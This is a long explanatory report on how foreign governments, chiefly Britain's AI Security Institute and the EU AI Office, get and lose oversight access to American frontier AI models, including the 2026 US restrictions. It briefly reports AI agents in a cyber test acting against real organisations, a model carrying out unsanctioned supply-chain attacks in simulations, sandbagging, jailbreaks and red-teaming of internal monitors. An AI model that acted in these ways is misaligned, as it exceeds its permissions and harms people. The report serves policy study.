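# Foreign oversight of frontier AI when the host state makes it a national security project

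## What access do foreign governments have to frontier AI, and what does it rest on?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and in late 2026 the strongest come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of them American. A company's host state is the country whose law governs it. A misused or faulty model can cause harm in any country, including those with no legal authority over the company that built it, so several governments have set out to examine the models. A foreign overseer is a government body outside the host state that has or seeks the means to do this.

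Most foreign overseers belong to middle powers, states with influence and resources but no leading frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one. It treats France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though with less computing power than the survey's threshold for the frontier. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the survey are legally binding. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction surveyed legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and almost no evaluation body has the power to act on what it finds.

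### What an overseer can receive

Oversight access is a government's ability to test a model, or to see information about it, in order to judge its risks. The shallowest kind is what evaluators call black-box access, in which the overseer sends prompts through an interface and reads the answers, as a customer would. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), consider it enough for basic assurance and for spotting vulnerabilities. An overseer can use it to learn whether a model completes a simulated cyberattack, for example. But testers can try only a limited number of prompts, and their assumptions shape which ones they try, so a model may have capabilities they fail to find. Stephen Casper and others, whom Hurel and colleagues cite, add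 that explanations drawn from outputs alone may misidentify what caused those outputs.

Grey-box access lets an overseer see part of a model's inner workings. This might include the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The overseer may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the overseer's own data, and read documents on how the developer trained and safeguarded it. This access helps testers draw out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. It matters most where a model may be sandbagging (performing below its ability on a test). In December 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published an exercise that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

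Some questions require testing a model without its safeguards. Developers train their products to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, so a test of the product measures ability and refusal together. Removing the safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got past them, as people do. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks (inputs that defeat the safeguards) against the best-defended systems. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, commits its signatories to giving external evaluators versions without safeguards where appropriate.

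Pre-release access means access before the public or ordinary customers can use a model, and it can be of any depth. It produces findings while the developer can still strengthen a safeguard or delay the launch. But testers often work on a development snapshot, which may differ from the final product, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (June 2026) argues that pre-release assessments cannot on their own establish how a model will perform in a real operation. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) describes risks that now emerge during development, when the developer may not yet have sent outsiders anything to test.

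Documents and test results are the easiest things for a developer to hand over. An overseer can learn from them which dangers the company looked for, how it tested and what it concluded. It can compare those conclusions with its own, but it cannot learn what the company left out.

White-box access is the deepest level. It covers the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), its architecture, its internal activity as it runs and the data that trained it. Hurel and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate risk assessments. If an overseer inspects the weights on the developer's own machines, the developer can later end that access. But anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, and the developer cannot stop them by switching off an account. Handing over the weights is therefore the form of access a developer has most reason to fear,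 and Hurel and colleagues include theft of the model in their seven categories of risk.

Overseers can study open-weight models without asking permission because anyone can download them, but these models trail the frontier. In 2026, UK AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. An overseer that lost all other access could still see roughly where the frontier stood half a year earlier, at least on cyber tasks.

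An overseer could also place staff inside the developer, where they could see models still in training, the company's internal uses of them, and the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour, none of which an interface shows. UK AISI has come close to this with its Control Red Team, which attacks frontier companies' internal monitors to find out how they fail.

### Customers, defenders and overseers

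RUSI separates three communities that seek access to frontier models: governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and cybersecurity researchers and companies that use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's Project Glasswing serves this last group, the cyber defenders. Ordinary customers are a fourth group, by far the largest. Customers want the finished product with its safeguards on, while defenders may want some safeguards relaxed. Overseers need to know what the most dangerous users could do with the model, and oversight loses much of its purpose if they first see the model on launch day.

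A restriction on one group still tends to affect the others. They all use the same model on the same company's servers, and a government that fears a model's abilities will usually restrict access by model and nationality, whatever the user's purpose. The American directive of June 2026 told Anthropic to suspend access to two models for "any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not cleanly separate foreign nationals from other users, so it cut off every customer. Such an order would also cover any foreign official whom a developer had let work inside the company.

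Governments that depend on foreign AI as customers can also find it harder to oversee it. In December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory independent testing of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Reynolds warned that if Britain alone passed such a law, it could restrict the country's access to technology from overseas.

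### UK AISI and the goodwill of developers

Britain has the longest record as a foreign overseer. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and the London-based Google DeepMind would give British researchers early access to their models (Morrison, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*). That November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government founded the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified state testing on the grounds that developers' own safety research followed no common standard and that only governments could run evaluations that draw on secret national security knowledge.

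That second reason also explains what a company gains by giving the institute access. The institute can check a model against threats that the company's staff may not know about, and it reports the weaknesses it finds. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, described "voluntary collaborations" in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute in-depth access to their models, along with non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Google DeepMind signed a new research memorandum with the institute in December 2025, and Microsoft began a collaboration in May 2026.

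UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its own list of work shows that it assessed a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In spring 2026 it tested the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from end to end. That summer the institute assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the American government's testing centre. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

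It is harder to establish how much of this work took place before release. In January 2026 a member of parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute its Gemini 3 model before launch, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many requests for access were refused. In 2024 a parliamentary committee voiced concern at accounts that the institute had been unable to obtain some models despite the promises made at Bletchley, Computer Weekly reported.

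None of these arrangements is backed by law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model without new legislation. In a June 2026 debate that appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told parliament that the institute had early access because developers respected it. But a developer can end that access without breaking any rule by not submitting its next model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month in the autumn of 2026 when Anthropic did not submit a model.

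The host state can also end the arrangement, and may only need to ask. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Access resumed after 17 days. Britain had no legal recourse during the interruption because it had no enforceable agreement with the companies.

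An accident in the tester's own laboratory can also put access at risk. In July 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. Schwab and colleagues reported nineteen such events across ten runs. The institute has since tightened the security of its test systems. Two American developers disclosed similar failures in the same month, so the problem is not unique to the British testers, but the episode gives a reluctant developer or host state a reason to withhold a model from foreign testers.

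The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published in November, names the lack of statutory powers of access as one of ten gaps in Britain's rules. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that UK AISI will see a model before release, or that anything will be done if the institute and the company disagree about its safety. Ministers have taken different positions. Narayan defended the voluntary system in August without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), while Reynolds argued against one in December. UK AISI said in October that it did not seek to mandate requirements for developers. One argument for that position is that legal powers might weaken the companies' confidence in the institute, on which its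 present access depends. RUSI observes that companies hesitate to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator.

### Memoranda between institutes

Governments also get access to models through one another. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and model access. Later that year they jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June.

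An institute can share findings and methods under such an agreement, but it cannot make a developer give its partner access. The American side of the 2024 agreement depended on voluntary arrangements with companies. Either government can leave such a memorandum or stop acting on it, and a change of mission on one side can leave it with little substance. In 2025 the American government refocused its institute on national security and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Joint work continued, as the Kimi K3 assessment shows, but the partnership did not prevent the White House's request of September 2026. Overseers that learn about models second-hand are more exposed. If Australia learns about an unreleased American model mainly from British colleagues, an order that stops the British tests also cuts off Australia's main source of information, even if nobody in Washington considered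 Australia.

### The EU's legal power

Only the European Union has written a right of access to general-purpose models into binding law. The AI Act gives this right to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 91 allows the Office to demand documents and information. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may also require access to the model, which can extend beyond the ordinary interface to source code. Article 93 covers corrective measures, up to taking a model off the market, and Article 101 sets fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

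The EU AI Office began with formal requests for information, sending the first on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into outside organisations during the summer, and had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers those incidents. Staffing is another constraint, as the evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The required depth of access is also unsettled, because the Code of Practice promises evaluators "sufficient access, information,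 time and resources" without defining "sufficient".

A developer that refuses the EU access risks a fine and the loss of a large market, whereas it can end UK AISI's access by declining. It can still keep a model out of Europe, because the Act applies to foreign companies through what they supply there. EU legislators could also narrow the power, and they have already postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The host state could forbid the developer to comply, which would force it to disobey either the host state or the EU.

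## Why might foreign access end when it matters most?

Voluntary access can end at any time. If it ended at random, an overseer might miss a few models and catch up later. But there is an argument that access will most likely end just when the overseer needs it. A government has little reason to stop an ally from testing a weak chatbot, and the ally would lose little if it did. Both sides have more at stake once models can break into classified networks or give their owner a military lead. The argument has four premises:

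1. The more capable models become, the more outside oversight is worth.
2. The more capable they become, the stronger the host state's motive to keep foreigners away from them.
3. As the host state pulls ahead, foreign governments have less to offer or withhold in return for access.
4. The host state can shut foreigners out quickly, before they have time to respond.

If all four hold, the chance of losing access rises as access becomes more valuable. An overseer could test dozens of models over several years and then see none of the ones that mattered most. Something similar happened in 1946, when the United States closed its nuclear research to Britain, which had helped it build the bomb. The argument holds even if the host state is not hostile, as long as its government fears leaks more and needs its allies less each year.

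### What timing does to the value of access

The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has measured the value of oversight or the odds of losing it. Suppose AI passes through three stages of capability. At each later stage, access is more valuable, but the overseer is less likely to still have it.

| Stage | Value of access | Probability that access survives | Value the overseer can expect to keep |
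|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Late | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| All stages | 14 in total | 0.58 on average | 4.75 in total |

An average survival of 58 percent sounds tolerable. But the overseer can expect to keep only 4.75 of the 14 units of value, or 34 percent, because most of the value lies in the stage where access is least likely to survive. A formula separates the two effects:

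share kept = average survival + (covariance of value and survival ÷ average value)

Covariance is negative when one quantity tends to rise as the other falls. Here it is about −1.14, which is 24 percent of the average value of 4.67, so the bad timing reduces the share of the value the overseer keeps by 24 percentage points. If access survived with the same probability of 0.58 at every stage, the covariance would be zero and the overseer would keep 58 percent of the value.

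The result depends heavily on the value of late-stage access. If that value is 3 instead of 10, the overseer keeps 3.35 of 7 units, or 48 percent, and the bad timing lowers the share by only about 10 points. People who expect late models to be only slightly more dangerous than earlier ones have less reason to worry about timing. People who accept the figure of 10 should focus mostly on the late stage, because raising survival there from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 2 units, while making access certain at both earlier stages adds only 1.25.

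### Whether oversight grows in value

In a commentary for RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel notes that outside evaluators will need deeper access as models grow more sophisticated if they are to help developers find jailbreaks and other security problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Such findings matter more as models become more capable. A jailbreak that gets offensive jokes out of a weak chatbot does little harm, but one that works on a model able to run a cyberattack could hurt people in any country.

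Outside testers are also more valuable if the host state's own testers stop publishing their findings. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, officials directed the American testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its reports. The centre will probably keep evaluating models inside the government, but allies may no longer learn what it finds. A government racing a rival also has reasons to play down the faults of its own best model. A foreign institute has fewer such reasons, although it might agree to keep quiet to stay on good terms with the developers.

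Still, a finding matters only if it changes what somebody does. Most foreign overseers cannot stop a release, so a British finding about an American model helps either by persuading the developer or Washington to act, or by giving Britain time to prepare. In a race, persuasion may well get harder, but preparation may get more useful, because a government that learns what the next model could do to its hospitals or power grid can start on defences earlier. Whether late access deserves a value of 10 or 3 depends largely on which effect is stronger, and there is little evidence either way.

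An overseer may also keep using what it learned from early access after that access ends. UK AISI has trained staff and built Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use it. If the institute lost access to closed models, it could run the same tools on open-weight models and use the results to estimate what the closed ones can do. In the invented example, if such lessons let a shut-out overseer recover 3 of the 10 units at the late stage, the share it keeps rises from 34 to 51 percent.

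That is a large correction, but it depends on lessons from old models applying to new ones. Methods and trained staff stay useful longer than knowledge of any one system. Estimates from older models are least reliable when a new model has an ability none of them had, which is also when an overseer would most want to examine the new model directly.

### The host state's case for exclusion

A host government can shut out an ally in good faith, most simply because it wants to repair its own systems first. The think tank Al Habtoor Research Centre recounts what Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing about a government test of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. Citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, Warner said Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Anyone who can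 run such a model without its safeguards might find the same flaws, so each additional tester adds to the danger until the government has fixed them. A senior official gave this reason for the White House's September 2026 request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold models from British testers, as Stan and Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) both reported.

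The host state may also worry about leaks. Every government that receives access adds staff, buildings and networks that the host state cannot vet or monitor, and a friendly country may contain companies with ties to an adversary. The Social Cyber Institute notes press reports that Washington was concerned in June partly because Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company with links to China. That company was a customer, not an overseer, but an official who worries about access for foreign customers is likely to worry about access for foreign overseers too.

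A foreign testing agency is also an attractive target for spies because it may be allowed to switch off a model's safeguards. UK AISI says that, as a trusted testing partner, it can disable the filters that developers put around their models. In the cyber test that went wrong in July 2026, it had switched them off and deliberately given the AI agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could achieve. The institute did not think the test caused any real-world harm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. An intruder who took over a tester's account would have a model with fewer safeguards than any customer gets, and could use it for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one.

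Intelligence agencies have a further reason to keep foreigners away from new models, which governments are less likely to discuss in public. Leicht points out in *Cut Off* (May 2026) that the NSA keeps some software flaws secret so that it can use them to break into other people's systems. A model that finds those flaws lets others repair them, so the agency would want to know which ones a new model can find and use them before they are fixed. If foreigners test the model at the same time, they may learn which flaws the Americans are likely to know about, or patch them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Once a government uses a model in this way, a test report on the model could also reveal information about its espionage.

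### How far safeguards answer the case

The host state's wish to patch its own systems first justifies delaying an ally's access, but does not by itself justify a lasting exclusion, because the state can let the ally in once the repairs are done. In September, however, the senior official described the American review as the policy for every new frontier model, so the delay would recur with each one. If companies release models every few months and the review takes weeks, the foreign tester is always behind and may see each model only after launch. Stan reported that the official also gave a reason that patching would not remove: "Because they're American companies."

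Governments already know many security measures against leaks and theft. Hurel lists principles long familiar in information security, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time and for a stated purpose. A tester can prompt a model with its filters off without having a copy of the weights. The developer can keep the model on its own machines, record every query and cut the connection if something looks wrong. Developers could grant deeper access only to people who have passed security checks, or only inside a guarded building.

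Tight security can make foreign access safer for the host state, but it doesn't make that access harder to end. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led AI project that American allies would join. The project's computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. The paper cites the Five Eyes as a precedent. The members of this intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have convinced Washington that they can protect sensitive material. The paper concedes, however, that the American government may not want to share. Allied staff working in an American building under American clearance would also need the host state's permission to enter, and perhaps to tell their own government what they saw.

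Hurel would add public rules. A government could publish what triggers a review and what a foreign partner must do to qualify as trusted, even if it kept the details of particular threats secret. An ally could then improve its security to meet a known standard. Now it has to guess why it was left out.

Outside testers also protect the host state. The dozens of vulnerabilities that UK AISI found were in models that Americans use too. Chatham House argues that excluding allied safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis caused by AI, and weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need to manage one together. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks within months, so exclusion can protect a particular capability only for a while, although a few months could be decisive if progress were fast enough.

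These replies work best against theft and worst against the concern about intelligence methods. A tester in a guarded room without a telephone still learns what the model can do, which may be what the host state wants to keep secret. Graded access can limit the problem, for example by letting allies test a model's biological knowledge or its tendency to deceive but not its best hacking skills. But the more a government uses AI for spying and war, the more of each model it will want to exclude from testing. The motive to restrict access seems likely to grow as models improve, even if allies' security becomes excellent.

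### Securitisation

A motive to exclude becomes a policy only if officials can act on it. International relations scholars explain how that happens with the theory of securitisation, the process by which people in authority recast an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. The theory comes from the Copenhagen School, in particular from a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In their view, as *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) summarises it, an issue becomes a security matter when somebody successfully presents it as an existential threat. The theory does not settle whether the issue is in fact dangerous.

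*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) describes two steps in making an issue a matter of national security. First, a credible speaker, such as a president or an intelligence chief, says that something threatens the nation's survival and is too urgent for normal procedure. Then an audience, such as the legislature or the public, accepts the claim and tolerates the emergency measures. People do this more readily when the threat is abstract, because few can check the claim against their own experience. Advanced AI fits this description, since most voters have used a chatbot but few have seen a model attack a network.

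Hurel applies the idea to access. She points to officials who call models "capabilities", and to British and American testing bodies that have moved from "safety" towards "security" in their names or missions. Her main example is an American executive order of June 2026 that asks developers to let the US government preview certain models before any other partner, with a classified threshold deciding which models count. Hurel accepts that frontier AI warrants some security attention, but she objects that a small group now decides who may use the models and when, on terms that nobody outside can see. She contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, which can also demand access to models but does so under a published law.

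Whatever the host state's motives, if a few officials decide under a secret threshold, an ally that wants to offer better security or narrower tests may have nobody to make the offer to and no stated criterion to meet. Its foreign ministry can still complain, but it cannot show that the officials misapplied their own threshold.

It is less clear how often securitisation ends in exclusion. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) holds that governments have taken authority over every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that materially changed the power of states. But its claim covers only national security uses, and a government can control those while leaving foreigners free to study or buy the technology. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe how US controls on encryption failed. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption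 as a munition and restricted its export, but researchers published the mathematics, programmers shared the code, industry lobbied against the rules, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled them. Closed AI models are easier to restrict than encryption was, since outsiders cannot copy a model that runs only on its developer's machines. Securitisation theory gives little guidance on what to expect. According to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, it explains how AI reached the security agenda better than it explains what governments then do, which depends on their existing institutions.

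### Whether allies lose their leverage

Foreign states may lose leverage as the host state pulls ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could turn international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". States now have to bargain with each other because no authority stands above them, but in a hierarchy the leading state could set the terms. An essay from the research group Forethought argues that the longer middle powers wait to make demands, the less leverage they will have, because the United States will have pulled further ahead. By then, even a penalty they had agreed on in advance might be too small to deter the United States.

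Before that point, though, a race may make allies more useful. Forethought stresses that it is unclear whether the United States or China will develop superintelligence first, so Washington needs the chips, equipment and diplomatic support its allies provide. Some of the president's supporters also want to share American AI widely. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned in June 2026 that restricting access to the best models would undercut the strategy for winning the race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

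An ally's usefulness gives it leverage only if it is willing to withhold its help. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. The United States evidently wanted European help and got it without first opening its models. Sacks's argument also concerns customers more than overseers. A host state could sell the finished product to every ally, gain money and influence, and still refuse to let foreign officials test models before release.

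If the race does help, and raises survival at the middle stage of the invented example from 0.6 to 0.8, the overseer keeps 38 percent of the value instead of 34. The gain is small because most of the value is in the last stage, and leverage that ends when one side wins the race does little to protect access then.

Exclusion might also drive allies to build their own frontier AI, and the prospect of that could restrain the host state. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The combined cost ran to tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude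 that when one state controls a capability the whole world needs, even its friends will duplicate it because they can never fully believe its assurances. They think AI is the harder case, since private companies own the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

The comparison with a navigation system is a better guide to how excluded allies feel than to what they can do. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves estimate that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier AI. Training costs grow by a factor of two to three and a half a year, and staying at the frontier requires a better model every few months, whereas a navigation system does not need replacing that often. Excluded countries can instead turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Hurel notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen,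 a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. An American government that cares about its influence has some reason to avoid pushing other countries toward Chinese models.

Galileo gave Europeans the satellite navigation service they feared losing. A European frontier model would give them a model to use, but it would not show them what an unreleased American model can do. Threatening to build a rival can therefore protect oversight only if it convinces the host state that shutting foreign overseers out would harm its own interests too much.

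### How quickly the host state can act

An export rule on chips stops new shipments, but buyers keep the chips they already have. When a model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can cut off access at once, leaving the user with nothing to run. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a producing state can withdraw access in days, without notice and regardless of alliances. In September, a request to the developers was enough to cut off access.

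Access returned almost as quickly as it had ended, so a short exclusion need not do much lasting damage. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presented the reversal as a sign of a softer stance on international AI safety work. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the objection that the 2026 restrictions were an aberration, and answer that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. They admit that they are generalising from a single episode.

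The return in October depended on the host state changing its mind while it still had reasons to want allied goodwill. If the argument is right, those reasons will weaken, so a quick return from an early exclusion is little evidence that a later one would end quickly. A fast cut-off also does the most harm to an overseer whose remedies are slow, and passing a law, negotiating a treaty or building computing capacity takes years. If an ally begins only after losing access, the models it wanted to examine may be in use before it has anything to bargain with.

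## What happened when the United States restricted foreign access in 2026?

The American government interrupted foreign access to frontier models twice in 2026. In June it placed two Anthropic models under an export control, which requires a company to get a government licence before providing goods, software or technology to foreigners. Both customers and overseers lost access to the models. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI. Both times it changed course within weeks.

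### The order of 12 June

Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, after working with the American government, UK AISI and private testers, who tried to break the model's safeguards.

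Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The company gave its account that evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Outlook Business reported that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it could not quickly sort users by nationality. Its other models stayed online. A foreign tester halfway through an evaluation that afternoon would not have had time to finish it.

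According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood from officials that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials feared users could then reach the stronger hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it saw were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It obeyed the order but published these objections.

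Reports disagree about what prompted the order. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces it to an Amazon researcher, whose finding Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed to officials. SiliconANGLE (2026) instead pointed to UK AISI, whose red team leader, Xander Davies, had written on 9 June that his colleagues built a jailbreak for single questions in a few hours and extended it to some multi-step tasks in two more days. If that post prompted the order, a foreign overseer's finding helped cause a ban that covered foreign overseers. But the technique Anthropic described does not resemble the British one, and SiliconANGLE had no confirmation, so the Amazon account has better support. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) cites a single unnamed source who said officials acted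 partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos 5.

A ban on foreigners was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since Americans could use the jailbreak too. According to City AM, officials reportedly wanted to force Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely while they assessed the danger, and had not set out to exclude Britain or Europe. Bove cites a Politico report consistent with this, which said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If officials were targeting the product and used nationality only as the legal means, the June order is weaker evidence of Washington's attitude to allies than its wording suggests.

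### Who lost what

Anthropic's foreign employees and the public lost access to the two models. Cyber defenders in allied countries also lost access, and Chatham House lists them among those the order covered. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that Anthropic had by then expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

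Anthropic offered the European Union Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order ended the offer within days. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing and then learned that it would get no access. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, both existing members, confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had shared in April, which Lutnick's order did not name. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept the preview. The Next Web saw a pattern of American security firms keeping access while a European agency was left out. Two firms are thin evidence for a pattern, but Anthropic clearly had discretion over access that the order did not address.

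The order also affected the American government. Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5. The agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, lost it because they had used it through Glasswing. The agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements. Defense One also reported that an American official had told The Economist's defence editor that Senator Warner, who had spoken of a break-in to classified systems, had misunderstood the head of the NSA. The official said Mythos had been used in an authorised exercise on internal networks. The exercise may still have uncovered flaws that needed repair, but it was not the runaway break-in that many people inferred.

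It is unclear whether UK AISI kept its access in those weeks. Its staff are foreign nationals, so the order covered them. Narayan, the AI minister, complained that week that everyone in Britain had lost the most advanced AI in the world, which, taken literally, includes the institute. Chatham House also counted allied safety institutes among those that American limits shut out. Neither gave any detail about the institute's accounts. The institute had evaluated Mythos Preview in April, so it may have kept that version, as Cisco did. Its list of publications contains no post about its access during the ban. It had Mythos 5 again by 25 July, when it began the cyber tests that went wrong. eWeek says those tests used Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

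### The request for an exemption

Over the weekend after the order, the government of Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, lobbied the White House to restore British access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* takes this account from the Telegraph. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. The New York Post reported that Starmer had asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies, in a story reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). An administration official told the Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical".

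These accounts agree but rely on unnamed sources, and none includes a denial from either government. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* quotes a White House official who said only that the president's team had an open line to allies. The accounts describe a request on behalf of customers but mention no separate request for UK AISI, which had a stronger claim to special treatment because testers look for the kind of flaw that worried Washington.

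The refusal makes some sense if officials wanted the models offline altogether, because an exemption for Britain would have put them back in use. City AM reported that officials thought a worldwide rollback more likely than one for a particular ally. At the G7 summit in Évian that week, leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies. According to RUSI, the leaders' meeting with AI executives did not take up the order and produced nothing conclusive.

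Other allies drew lessons about depending on American AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that governments would be at fault if they failed to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Narayan called for more "sovereign AI capability", and British companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a fully sovereign frontier model. The order strengthened the case for such projects, but Britain had already set up a £500 million fund for home-grown developers. These reactions concerned the use of AI, and hardly anybody in public office spoke of losing the ability to test American models.

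### Americans first, then everybody else

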